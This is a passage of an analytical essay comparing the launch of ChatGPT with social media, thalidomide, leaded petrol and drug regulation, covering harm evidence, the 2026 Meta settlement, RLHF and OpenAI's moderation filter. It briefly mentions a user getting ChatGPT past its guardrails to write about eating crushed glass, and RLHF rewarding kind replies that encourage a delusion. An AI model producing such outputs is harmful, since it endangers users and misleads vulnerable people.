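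Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, reviewed Haidt's book for *Nature* under the title *The great rewiring* (2024). She wrote that hundreds of researchers had looked for the large effects he describes and had mostly found no associations, or small and mixed ones. She thinks the associations that do appear may arise because young people who already have mental health problems use the platforms more, or differently. She also warned that blaming phones could distract from causes such as poverty, violence and discrimination.

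Much of the argument about the size of the link goes back to *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (Orben and Przybylski, 2019). They analysed data on more than 350,000 adolescents in thousands of defensible ways and found that technology use explained at most 0.4 per cent of the variation in well-being. Haidt and the psychologist Jean Twenge objected that the analysis combined television with Instagram and boys with girls. For girls' social media use alone, Haidt, Twenge and their colleagues found correlations of roughly 0.1 to 0.2.

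These results are closer than they sound. The share of variation explained is the square of the correlation, so 0.4 per cent corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06, and a correlation of 0.2 explains 4 per cent. Orben's later work also found periods of greater sensitivity to social media, at about 11 to 13 for girls and 14 to 15 for boys. Both sides can accept that the average association is small and that some groups fare worse. Neither correlation shows the direction of causation.

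They disagree more deeply about effects that comparisons between individuals cannot detect. Haidt holds that social media changed childhood even for children who stayed off it, because their friends were looking at screens. If so, deactivation experiments understate the harm, because a volunteer who quits still has the same altered social life. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn and colleagues, 2025) gives this some support. American students wanted an average of $59 to leave TikTok for four weeks while others stayed, but would have paid $28 for everyone at their university, including themselves, to leave. Many people therefore use a product that they would prefer nobody had, and the $100 that Facebook users demanded in the earlier experiment is a poor guide to whether Facebook made them better off.

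But a trap of this kind shows only that people dislike their situation, not that it made them ill. Odgers is right that Haidt's claim that social media made a generation ill goes beyond the experimental evidence. The evidence supports a modest average harm, probably greater for some girls, but it does not show that social media caused most of the rise in depression.

In a 2024 Harris Poll of about 1,000 American adults aged 18 to 27, conducted with Jonathan Haidt, 47 per cent wished that nobody had invented TikTok, compared with 34 per cent for Instagram and 15 per cent for YouTube. The precedent of social media supports the prediction that many people will come to regret a widely used product, though those who regretted Instagram were a minority even in the generation that grew up with it.

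### The verdicts of 2026

Two juries found against social media companies in March 2026. In Santa Fe, a jury found that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, had misled New Mexico's consumers about the safety of its platforms, and set penalties of $375 million. In Los Angeles, a jury found Meta and Google's YouTube negligent towards a 20-year-old woman who had used their products since childhood. It awarded her a total of $6 million. TikTok and Snap, the maker of Snapchat, had settled with her before the trial.

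The jurors in the Los Angeles case had to decide whether the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in causing harm to one person. In a California civil case, only nine of twelve jurors need to find this more likely than not. Their finding about her could be correct even if the average effect on teenagers was close to zero.

Meta lost again in New Mexico's case in August, when a judgment against it reached nearly $1 billion, according to the privacy group EPIC. On 18 August, a federal trial opened in Oakland, California, in which four states accused Meta of designing its platforms to hook children. Meta settled eight days later.

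### What Meta agreed to pay and change

Reports of the settlement gave its value as anything from $12 billion to $18 billion. The participants were counting different things.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $12.19 billion | What Meta owes the main group of states over ten years, whatever its rivals do |
| $16.7 billion | The maximum reported from the court filing |
| $17.1 billion | About $12.1 billion guaranteed and $5 billion conditional, in the District of Columbia's account |
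| $18 billion | Meta's own total, with $12.7 billion guaranteed and $5.3 billion conditional |

Insurance Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims* (2026) gives the first figure as the sum Meta is formally required to pay. Claims Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $16.7 Billion in Social Media Case* (2026) takes the second figure from the filing. *Don't praise Meta 'for what the court orders them to do'* (Gioino, 2026) compares the other two figures and notes that the attorneys general disagreed on the guaranteed amount.

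Texas probably accounts for most of the gap between $17.1 billion and $18 billion, because it made a separate deal for more than $1 billion (Texas Tribune, 2026). The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists a coalition of 51 attorneys general, from 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, that does not include Texas. Meta (2026) counts 52. Adding Texas also explains why *META REACHES $18B SETTLEMENT WITH STATES* (Ortutay, Chan and Huamani) puts the number of states at 48, with only New Mexico and Florida outside the settlement.

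Meta will pay the conditional money only if its competitors TikTok and YouTube adopt similar time limits, night-time blocks and age checks, and each pays a matching sum (Fortune, 2026). Connecticut's attorney general also named Snapchat. If Meta pays the guaranteed $12.19 billion in ten equal annual instalments starting in a year, the total is worth about $9.4 billion today at an interest rate of 5 per cent. Gioino puts Meta's market value at $1.46 trillion.

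Meta must make the design changes whether or not its competitors accept similar terms. By default, users under 18 get two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram and no access between midnight and 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either limit. Meta must silence notifications overnight and during school hours, hide like counts, remove filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, and offer a feed that is not personalised by an algorithm. It must answer 90 per cent of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours. If competitors accept similar terms, the daily limit falls to one hour and the overnight block runs from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m.

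Meta also has a year to sort its users into under-13s, teenagers and adults to a set standard of accuracy. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that an independent auditor will have access to the company's raw data and staff. But the auditor's recommendations will not bind Meta, and the states will probably have to keep the reports confidential. The deal does not restrict infinite scroll. New Mexico's attorney general complained that it also omits protections his state had already won at trial (Gioino, 2026, *Meta’s $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*).

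Most of these measures required no scientific advance. Facebook could have blocked teenagers' access at midnight as early as 2006, and it could have hidden like counts from the day it introduced them. This is good support for the feasibility premise of the regret argument, but a safeguard can be feasible and popular without doing much good. When Instagram tested hiding likes in a pilot called Project Daisy, its researchers found no change in overall measures of well-being, according to the documents that Haugen disclosed.

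### Why the settlement does not prove harm

Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing. It may have settled because it expected to lose, but settling could have made sense even if it expected to win. The states had signalled that they might seek about $200 billion. Leaving aside legal fees and the cost of the design changes, paying $12.19 billion would make sense even if Meta thought it had only slightly more than a 6 per cent chance of losing that much.

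The states could also have won much of their case without showing that Instagram makes teenagers depressed. *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (Calvert, 2026) sorts the allegations into deceptive statements about risk, features that induce compulsive use, and the collection of data from under-13s without parental consent. A company can break the children's privacy law without harming any child's mental health, and the fines grow with the number of violations.

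Jess Nall, a lawyer who has spent 25 years defending technology companies, told Gioino that agreeing to change the platforms comes close to admitting that the old versions were a problem. The public will probably see it that way, but the agreement is weak evidence. American federal courts generally refuse to treat a settlement or a later safety improvement as proof of fault, partly so that companies are not afraid to make improvements. Nall also explained Meta's long-standing defence that nobody can prove which platform caused a teenager's problems when teenagers use several. This is a fair point about individual cases, but it does not apply to the deactivation experiments, which changed one platform at a time.

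The trial contributes to the regret argument mainly through evidence about what Meta knew and when, which bears on whether it decided badly. EPIC says the states relied heavily on Meta's internal research and messages, which they obtained through the courts. Those documents are much weaker evidence of how many teenagers Meta harmed.

### How far the comparison holds for chatbots

Chatbots resemble social media in how fast they spread and in who holds the evidence. Meta's researchers were asking teenage girls about body image while outsiders had to rely on surveys of screen time, and the findings came out only through a leak and a lawsuit. Chatbot companies have an even greater advantage over outsiders because they can read conversations that, as Belli points out, no outside researcher can collect. This part of the precedent supports a duty to share data more than a delay in release. If the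 law had forced Facebook to publish its 2019 slide that year, parents and regulators would have had it two years sooner, regardless of the original launch date.

OpenAI also has an incentive to hold users' attention, as Meta does, but it was weaker at first. An advertising business earns more the longer people scroll. ChatGPT launched without advertisements, and every answer cost OpenAI money for computing, so a subscriber who used it heavily was less profitable than one who rarely did. The company still wanted people to come back, and adding advertisements brings its incentives closer to Meta's.

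The products differ more in how they can do harm. In the college study, Facebook hurt students mainly by showing them other students to envy. A chatbot instead gives one person advice, in its own words, on whatever that person has asked. Because the transcript records any dangerous advice, lawyers can trace an individual injury to a chatbot more directly than to a feed of thousands of posts. The law may also protect chatbot companies less. Section 230, an American statute of 1996, shields platforms from most liability for what their users post, but it is unsettled whether the statute covers text that a company's own model writes. Nall expects the unresolved questions about Section 230 and free speech to reach "every AI company and every AI startup".

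Chatbots also don't create the same trap. A teenager who leaves Instagram loses contact with friends, which doesn't happen when she stops talking to a chatbot about her problems. Pupils do face some pressure to use chatbots at school, because those who write their own essays compete with those who don't. Still, someone harmed by a chatbot can usually quit with less social loss, so the harm is more reversible than the harm from social media, unless she has come to depend on the chatbot in place of friends. For the same reason, experiments that ask individuals to stop using a chatbot should miss less of its effect than the Facebook experiments did.

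Chatbots also launched with more protections than Facebook did. In 2006 Facebook had an age rule, privacy settings and a way to report abuse, but nothing that shaped what a friend might say to a 13-year-old. A chatbot company controls the chatbot's replies as well as the platform, and ChatGPT used RLHF and moderation filters from its first day. So the criticism that Facebook grew first and added protections later applies only partly to chatbots. It applies most clearly to age checks, where ChatGPT started with no more than Facebook had.

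Facebook's launch was in one respect more careful than ChatGPT's, because the site took more than two and a half years to go from one university to the general public. That delay later allowed economists to determine how it affected students. The company had not planned the rollout as an experiment, and nobody analysed the data in time to affect the decision to open the site to 13-year-olds. OpenAI opened ChatGPT to much of the world on a single day, which left no comparable group still waiting for access. Admitting people from a waiting list by lottery over a few months would have produced better evidence than Facebook's rollout did, with a short delay for those admitted last.

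## Thalidomide, leaded petrol and the cost of excess caution

The sedative thalidomide comes close to a natural experiment on early release. A West German company sold it freely for four years, while American regulators kept it off the US market.

Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide over the counter in autumn 1957, under the name Contergan. West Germany then had no effective drug laws or oversight, according to *The Duogynon controversy and ignorance production in post-thalidomide West Germany*, a history of a later drug dispute. Advertisements called the pill "as harmless as a sugar cookie", DW reports, and the company recommended it for small children and for nausea in pregnancy. If a woman took it between about the 20th and 36th day after conception, it could stop her baby's arms or legs from forming properly. Grünenthal withdrew it in late November 1961, days after the paediatrician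 Widukind Lenz told the company he suspected the drug was causing birth defects. The Bundestag's *Spät- und Folgeschäden bei Contergan-Geschädigten* (2013) estimates that about 5,000 affected children in West Germany survived birth, and gives a death rate of around 40 per cent.

In the United States, Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide in September 1960. Approval was automatic after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. Frances Kelsey, a new medical officer there, found the evidence inadequate and kept objecting through several resubmissions, despite what the FDA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* calls "constant pressure from the company". The drug still reached some Americans because Richardson-Merrell had given samples to more than 1,200 doctors as a clinical trial. Tantibanchachai's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* reports that about 20,000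 patients took it. At least 207 of them were pregnant, and 17 had babies with malformations. The true number may be higher, since a lawsuit described in Scientific American alleges further victims, including one from an earlier trial by another company.

West Germany had roughly 3.8 million births while Contergan was on sale, so the drug affected about 1.3 in every thousand babies. At that rate, one year of sales in the United States would have affected more than 5,000 children.

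Kelsey did not know that thalidomide caused birth defects. She was worried about nerve damage in patients and about what the drug might do in pregnancy (Kim and Scialli, *Thalidomide*, 2011). The Cato Institute (2024), which generally opposes regulation, points out that the FDA was still reviewing the drug when news of the birth defects came from Europe, and argues that the agency might well have approved it. America therefore escaped because of about 14 months of delay, during which cases in German and Australian families provided the missing evidence. If every country had waited without testing the drug in pregnancy, the same harm would have come later. Thalidomide supports waiting when someone is running the right tests or when another country has already released the product.

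### What the tests of 1957 could have shown

Grünenthal never gave thalidomide to pregnant animals before selling it. The drug's suppliers later said that companies did not normally run such tests. Botting counters in *The History of Thalidomide* (2002) that the developer of meprobamate, a sedative, had mated treated rats and examined their young by 1954.

But a rat test might have missed the danger. Thalidomide often kills rat embryos, which the mother's body then absorbs, so an experimenter may see only a smaller litter of normal pups. Josef Warkany, a leading expert on birth defects, still doubted in April 1962 that thalidomide was to blame, partly because rats had not shown similar malformations. George Somers, chief pharmacologist at the drug's British distributor, did produce shortened forelimbs in rabbits within five months of the drug's withdrawal.

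Scientists still disagree about how reliably animal tests would have shown that thalidomide causes birth defects. *Are animal models predictive for humans?* quotes a survey of later experiments in about 10 strains of rats, 15 of mice and 11 breeds of rabbits, in which malformations appeared "only occasionally". Botting attributes many of the negative results to poor technique, because thalidomide breaks down quickly in alkaline solution and some experimenters were probably injecting inactive remains. On either account, a conscientious company could have tested the drug on pregnant rats in 1957 and passed it. The FDA did not set standard tests for birth defects until 1966, in response to thalidomide.

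Grünenthal had much less excuse for ignoring the nerve damage. Doctors and pharmacists had been reporting side effects to the company since April 1959. When a neurologist wrote that October about three patients with damaged nerves, the company replied that "no such side effects have come to our notice". By the end of May 1961 there were at least 1,300 cases. Honest monitoring after release would have been enough for Grünenthal to withdraw the drug over nerve damage in early 1960, without any new test. Because deformities became steadily more common after 1959, withdrawing it then would probably have spared most of the children too.

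False information also delayed the discovery. In August 1961 the paediatrician Weicker found Contergan in five of 20 case histories, but he stopped suspecting the drug because someone had wrongly told him that Americans used it widely without any such births.

### Leaded petrol

Leaded petrol drew warnings from the start, but its harm took decades to measure. General Motors began promoting tetraethyl lead in the early 1920s to stop engines from knocking, although its engineers knew that ethanol also worked. In October 1924 the additive poisoned workers at the Bayway refinery in New Jersey. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* reports that most of those affected had convulsions and five died. The following April the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson correctly warned that conditions would "grow worse so gradually" that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the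 public or the government noticed. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* reproduces his speech.

The Surgeon General held a conference on 20 May 1925, and the makers of the lead additive suspended sales while a committee investigated. The committee examined about 250 drivers and garage workers over several months and reported in January 1926 that it saw no good grounds for a ban. It also warned that the result might be different after years of widespread use and asked for publicly funded studies to continue, but the government did not fund them. Sales resumed, and for the next four decades most of the research came from Robert Kehoe, whose laboratory at the University of Cincinnati depended on money from the additive's makers.

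Kehoe argued that some lead in the body was natural and harmless, partly because he had found it in Mexican villagers who lived far from traffic. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson calculated that modern people carried about a hundred times the natural amount, so Kehoe had been comparing one contaminated group with another.

The US Environmental Protection Agency first proposed a health-based limit on lead in petrol on 23 February 1972. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation* explains that the agency read the law as letting it act without "irrefutable evidence of harm". The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996, and Britain ended general sales in 2000. The industry resisted for almost as long. *Lessons from the removal of lead from gasoline* describes newspaper advertisements in which the additive maker Octel likened high-octane unleaded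 petrol to asbestos and cigarettes. It also says New Zealand's energy minister was wavering over the phase-out in late 1994. Algeria became the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars, in July 2021.

In 2022 McFarland, Hauer and Reuben estimated that Americans alive in 2015 had lost 824 million IQ points to childhood lead exposure, or about 2.6 each. They combined surveys of blood lead levels with records of leaded petrol use. The total includes exposure from paint and other sources. It is only approximate because it relies on observational studies of how lead affects IQ, but even half of it would be an enormous loss.

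Leaded petrol strongly supports the regret argument's premise that harm is foreseeable, since Henderson described the mechanism and the likely course of events. It gives less support to a short delay, because the makers paused sales for most of a year and the committee used that time to run a study too small and brief to detect a slow, widespread harm. No doctor could have seen a loss of 2.6 points in a single child. Finding it required decades of independent research, which the committee had requested but nobody funded.

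### The 1962 law and the drug lag

In October 1962, while thalidomide was in the headlines, Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments. Companies now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and could not sell it until the FDA had actively approved it. They also had to submit plans for clinical trials, keep records of who received the drug and report their findings. The trial rules addressed what had gone wrong in the United States, where doctors had given out thalidomide with no duty to follow up their patients. The requirement to prove effectiveness did not address that problem, because thalidomide was an effective sedative.

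According to Tantibanchachai, new drug approvals fell from an average of 46.2 a year before the law to 15.7 a year in the decade after it. Critics called the result a "drug lag", meaning both that fewer drugs appeared and that Americans got them later than Europeans did.

In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman made the first serious attempt to weigh the law's gains against its losses. He used the pre-1962 relationship between the size of the drug market and the number of new drugs to estimate how many would have appeared without the law. He then compared the value of the missing drugs with the money patients saved by not buying useless ones. He concluded that the law hurt consumers about as much as a "5-10 percent excise tax on all prescriptions sold" (quoted by Healthcare Economist).

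Peltzman attributed nearly the whole decline to the law, which is the main weakness of his estimate. The number of new drugs had started falling before 1962, and it also fell in Britain, which had no comparable law at the time. The American decline was steeper, so the law probably caused some of it. Counting drugs also treats a breakthrough and a minor variation on an old pill as equal losses. Peltzman inferred from doctors' continued prescribing that few useless drugs had been on sale, which assumes that doctors could tell which drugs worked.

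Later critics estimated the lives lost to delay. In 1978 William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist at the University of Rochester, estimated that practolol, a beta-blocker (a drug that slows the heart), could save 10,000 Americans a year. British doctors had been prescribing it since 1970, and in 1975 a trial of about 3,000 patients found fewer cardiac deaths among those who took it after a heart attack. The FDA approved no beta-blocker for that purpose until it accepted timolol in November 1981, a six-year delay that would amount to 60,000 deaths at Wardell's rate.

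That total depends heavily on when the delay began. The 1975 result was suggestive, but the convincing evidence came in April 1981 from a Norwegian trial in which 98 of 945 patients on timolol died, compared with 152 of 939 on a placebo. The FDA approved timolol seven months later. Wardell's rate gives about 6,000 deaths if the delay is counted from the Norwegian trial. Practolol was also a poor example, because it damaged some patients' eyes and caused sometimes fatal scarring in the abdomen, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s. American doctors could already prescribe a related drug, propranolol, for unapproved uses. The estimate also assumes they would have given the new drug to everyone who needed it, but many eligible patients were still leaving hospital without a beta-blocker in the 1990s.

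Even so, 6,000 deaths would exceed the number of affected children in West Germany, and hardly anyone has heard of those deaths. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Deadly Overcaution* acknowledges that the FDA's defenders say protection from bad drugs far outweighs such losses. They may be right, but they need numbers to show it, and the thalidomide case alone does not provide them.

The comparison with chatbots gives limited support to the case for early release. Estimates of lives lost to the drug lag rely on trials showing that a drug saved lives. Nobody had run such a trial of a general-purpose chatbot by November 2022, so any claim about lives lost by delaying one would have been a guess.

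### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The European Environment Agency has published two collections of case histories under the title *Late lessons from early warnings*. The first, in 2001, covered 14 hazards, including asbestos and mad cow disease, and drew twelve lessons about acting sooner. The second, in 2013, added more cases, including leaded petrol. Governments had been slow to act on every hazard in the first volume. Its editors had asked industry for examples of precautions that had proved unnecessary, but received no suitable ones.

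Hansen and Tickner tried to fill the gap in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the second volume. They collected 88 cases that other writers, mostly critics of regulation, had called false alarms. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted on a suspected risk and later science gave at least "high confidence", defined as 67 per cent or more, that the risk did not exist. A tally of their full list gives these totals.

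| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and cancer |
| No regulator acted | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is no reason to avoid precaution. But only one of the four false alarms they examine, food irradiation, involved keeping a useful technology off the market. Saccharin stayed on sale with a warning label. In the other two cases the mistake was to act too fast. The US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn in 1971 against a blight that did much less damage than expected. In 1976 the government set out to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu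 epidemic that never came. The government vaccinated 40 million people, and the vaccine caused some deaths. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic, which would have left the government free to vaccinate or not.

In *Regulatory False Positives*, the statistician Cox (2007) objected that an earlier version of the review labelled many highly uncertain risks as "real". For example, it sometimes treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values, and disputed statistical associations as proven causes. Such criteria could hide even a large number of false alarms. The published list supports his objection in places. It counts the flavouring monosodium glutamate as a real risk, although the FDA classes it as generally safe.

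The 32 unsettled cases matter more to the total. If half of them proved harmless after regulators had acted, false alarms would rise from 4 to 20, almost a quarter of the list. The evidence on some already points that way. In 2024, a review commissioned by the World Health Organization found no link between mobile phones and brain cancer. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases differently, and they published their criteria so that others could try.

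Their definition also leaves out harm from false alarms that no regulator endorsed. It lists Bendectin, a morning sickness drug sold by the same company that had tried to bring thalidomide to America, as an "unregulated alarm". Its maker stopped production in 1983 because of lawsuits over birth defects, though the studies did not show that it caused any. American women then had no approved treatment for a miserable condition until the FDA approved the same combination of ingredients again in 2013. This does not count as a false alarm because the pressure came from lawsuits, which chatbot companies also face.

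### Precedents without a denominator

Two researchers upheld four of the critics' 88 complaints, but that share doesn't show how often precaution goes wrong. Calculating the error rate would require a list of all precautionary regulations, including the thousands that nobody complained about. Comparing the four false alarms with the 14 missed dangers in the 2001 report is no better, because its editors chose cases in which dangers had been missed.

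The regret argument has the same problem when it relies on precedents. Suppose companies release 1,000 products quickly and ten are disasters. If people remember nine of the disasters but only one in a hundred of the successes, the well-known quick releases will be nine disasters and about ten successes. Quick release will seem to end in disaster about half the time, when the true rate is one in a hundred. Someone who collects useful drugs that the FDA delayed makes the opposite mistake, because that list omits the harmful drugs that delay kept off the market.

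The United States approved 46 new drugs a year in the decade before the 1962 law, or roughly 460 in total. One of them was MER/29, a cholesterol drug also sold by Richardson-Merrell, which caused cataracts and left the market in 1962. If there had been nine others as bad, about 2 per cent of new drugs would have been seriously harmful. That rate alone would not show that the old rules were good enough, since one drug as harmful as thalidomide can outweigh the benefits of many modest drugs.

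Nobody can count, even roughly, the technologies that were "released before adequate safeguards", because people apply that description only after something goes wrong. Social media, thalidomide and leaded petrol therefore cannot be used to estimate how likely a new product is to follow the same course, although they do show how harm can go unnoticed and who tends to control the evidence.

### What carries over to software

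Lead from car exhaust is still in city soil. By contrast, a company can correct a chatbot overnight, but only after someone notices the harm. Suppose a drug's harm takes four years to notice, as thalidomide's did, and the drug then takes six months to clear from pharmacies and homes. An instant recall would shorten people's exposure by only a ninth, so faster detection would help far more.

Harm from chatbots may also be harder to detect than harm from thalidomide was. The birth defects were so rare that three cases in about five weeks alarmed William McBride, an obstetrician at a Sydney hospital with 4,000 births a year. The worst harms attributed to chatbots, such as suicide and psychosis, are common without them. At the American suicide rate of about 14 per 100,000, roughly 14,000 of any 100 million people will kill themselves in a year. A chatbot that caused 100 more deaths would raise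 the total by 0.7 per cent, too little to stand out from ordinary yearly variation. A small effect on how well millions of pupils learn to write would be even harder to detect. In this respect chatbots are closer to leaded petrol, and the remedy is long-term studies that the manufacturer does not control, as the 1926 committee requested.

A mistaken delay does less harm when people have good alternatives. Hansen and Tickner observe that the slow approval of food irradiation did little harm to consumers because better hygiene could do much the same job. A student denied ChatGPT in 2022 would still have had search engines and teachers. Someone who could not afford a therapist had fewer alternatives, so a delay would have harmed that person more.

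Drug approval itself is a poor model for chatbots, because a pill keeps the same chemical structure for decades after the FDA reviews it, while a chatbot that passes a review in January may run on a different model by March. Reviewing each version for years would amount to a ban, but regulators who reviewed only the first would soon know little about the product people were using. The 1962 rules on trials fit software better, because a company can record who receives each version and what happens to them. Richardson-Merrell distributed thalidomide to 20,000 people in what it called a trial, but it learned very little because nobody had to follow them up.

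## The launch of ChatGPT in November 2022

OpenAI also presented ChatGPT as a kind of trial, calling it a "low-key research preview" and asking users to report problems. Unlike a trial, the release had no planned limit on the number of participants.

### Two weeks' notice

ChatGPT began as a chat window attached to GPT-3.5, a successor to OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3. According to The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024), the team gave it to about 50 friends and relatives, and roughly a tenth of them used it every day. Two testers, both company founders, talked to it for 12 to 16 hours a day.

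People at OpenAI disagreed about whether to release ChatGPT to the public. OODA Loop's *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap talks about ChatGPT launch, Dev Day* reports that executives spent an entire meeting on the question. Some staff wanted to wait for GPT-4, a much stronger model that was almost ready, and others wanted a more polished product. Meta had just withdrawn Galactica, a language model for scientists, after three days because it made up research. Altman and his cofounder John Schulman wanted to get AI to the public quickly, and Schulman made the final decision.

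In mid-November an OpenAI executive told staff to have the chatbot ready in two weeks, and the company released it 13 days later. *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race* (Roose, 2023) reports that some executives feared a rival would launch first and hoped feedback on an old model would improve the new one.

The team spent much of that time on red teaming, because nobody had yet tested the system for security weaknesses. But in these accounts, the people who favoured waiting wanted a better product and did not ask for more protections. The nearest thing to a safety objection comes from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. Dupré's *Head of ChatGPT Admits She Had Concerns About Releasing It Publicly* quotes her as saying that staff had "some trepidation about putting it out there".

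If OpenAI had waited, it would probably have launched ChatGPT with GPT-4 in early 2023. It released that model in March 2023 with a long safety report, and said it was 82 per cent less likely than GPT-3.5 to answer requests for disallowed content. A delay of about four months would therefore have given the public a better-behaved chatbot, though still without a working age check. However, OpenAI credited part of GPT-4's improvement to lessons from ChatGPT.

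Hardly anyone at OpenAI expected a large audience. The Atlantic, as quoted by the programmer Willison (2023), reported that many employees "including those in safety functions" did not realise the launch had happened. Others bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. The Verge describes a poll on the company's chat system in which most guesses fell between 10,000 and 50,000. One person suggested a million, which colleagues called wildly optimistic, but ChatGPT passed a million users in five days.

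Two people with knowledge of the figures told Roose that ChatGPT had more than 30 million users after two months. In *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, a post about Roose's column, Willison says he trusts that number more than the widely quoted 100 million, which a web-traffic firm estimated.

OpenAI's low forecasts make the launch easier to defend. At the illustrative rate used earlier, 100,000 users would produce about one serious case a year, and 30 million would produce 300. But the forecasts are a much weaker excuse for leaving sign-ups open afterwards, because by the second week of December the company knew they were wrong by a factor of ten or more. Roose reports that Altman asked Greg Brockman to delete a tweet announcing two million users because he thought it unwise to advertise such growth.

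OpenAI could have capped the number of users. Earlier in 2022, it had admitted people to its image generator, DALL·E 2, from a waiting list for about five months. ChatGPT often turned visitors away, but only because its servers were full.

### What the board knew

A nonprofit board oversaw OpenAI's business and could dismiss Altman. Helen Toner, a board member at the time, said on a podcast in 2024 that nobody had told the board about ChatGPT in advance and that "we learned about ChatGPT on Twitter", according to the South China Morning Post's *Former OpenAI director details ousting CEO Sam Altman*.

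Toner and two other former board members testified about this in spring 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Toner said she was not surprised, because she was used to the board being poorly informed (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*). Shivon Zilis said the whole board had voiced "extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication". Tasha McCauley also testified about Altman's failure to keep the board informed, and TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* includes the ChatGPT launch among the examples.

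Zilis is an interested witness. She works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Toner's account is stronger evidence because she had given it two years earlier. An advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, KTVU's *Live updates* reports. The case was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding mission, so the verdict does not show whether the launch was careful.

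The testimony shows a failure of oversight but reveals little about the safeguards. The company expected 50,000 users for a research demonstration and might reasonably have thought it too minor for the board. The board also might not have stopped the release. Toner testified that making AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry", with no clear-cut way to test for safety, so directors who asked for proof that ChatGPT was safe would not have received it.

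### How RLHF shaped the answers

The main protection was in the model itself. OpenAI had developed its version of RLHF for InstructGPT, an earlier model that followed written instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three-step method, for which OpenAI hired about 40 contractors.

1. The contractors wrote good answers to sample requests, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts.
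2. For another 33,000 prompts, the model produced several answers and the contractors ranked between four and nine of them from best to worst. The researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score.
3. GPT-3 then answered 31,000 further prompts, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation adjusted it towards answers with higher scores. A penalty kept it from drifting too far from the model produced in the first step.

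The reward model turns a difference in scores into a probability. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the chance that a contractor prefers A is

1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, a one-point lead gives 73 per cent, and a two-point lead gives 88 per cent. The contractors agreed with each other only about 73 per cent of the time, so the model was trained on inconsistent judgements.

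InstructGPT improved on GPT-3 in some respects but not others. On tasks such as summarising, where an answer should add nothing to the text supplied, it made things up in 21 per cent of cases, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. It produced about 25 per cent fewer toxic answers when the prompt asked it to be respectful, but did not improve significantly on two tests of social bias. During training, the researchers put helpfulness first when it conflicted with avoiding harm, and left the harder design choices for later.

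For ChatGPT, trainers also wrote whole conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant. They then ranked alternative versions of single replies. In *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023), Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, explains that the model now had to refuse tasks it was not supposed to do and make clear that it was an AI system. A reporter for VentureBeat (2022) asked for antisemitic jokes on launch day and was happy to find some guardrails in place. The same article mentions a user who had already got ChatGPT to write a story about the health benefits of eating crushed glass.

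OpenAI (2022) credited RLHF with "substantial reductions in harmful and untruthful outputs" when it announced ChatGPT, but gave no figures for the new model. The measured reductions were in a closely related model, and they concerned individual answers. A trainer who ranks replies one at a time can reward each for its kindness without noticing that 300 kind replies have encouraged a delusion.

### The moderation filter

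OpenAI also had a separate filter, the Moderation API, which it had offered free to developers that August (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022, *New and improved content moderation tooling*). It is a small language model retrained to estimate whether a text is sexual, hateful or violent, or promotes self-harm. It also scores three severe subcategories: sexual content involving minors, hateful threats and extremely graphic violence. OpenAI was still working on a harassment category.

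ChatGPT used the filter to "warn or block" some unsafe content. A flagged message could stay on the screen with a notice above it saying that it might break the content policy, and users could report mistakes. OpenAI did not explain which categories led to a warning and which to a block, and did not describe any step in which a person would respond to a flag.

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (2022), the filter team's technical paper, reports the filter's accuracy as a score, where 1 means catching every harmful text with no false alarms. The filter scored as follows on public test data.

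| Category | Score |
|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.97 |
| Self-harm | 0.81 |
| Hateful content | 0.80 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.76 |
| Violence | 0.74 |
| Hateful threats | 0.73 |
| Harassment | 0.62 |
| Extremely graphic violence | 0.61 |

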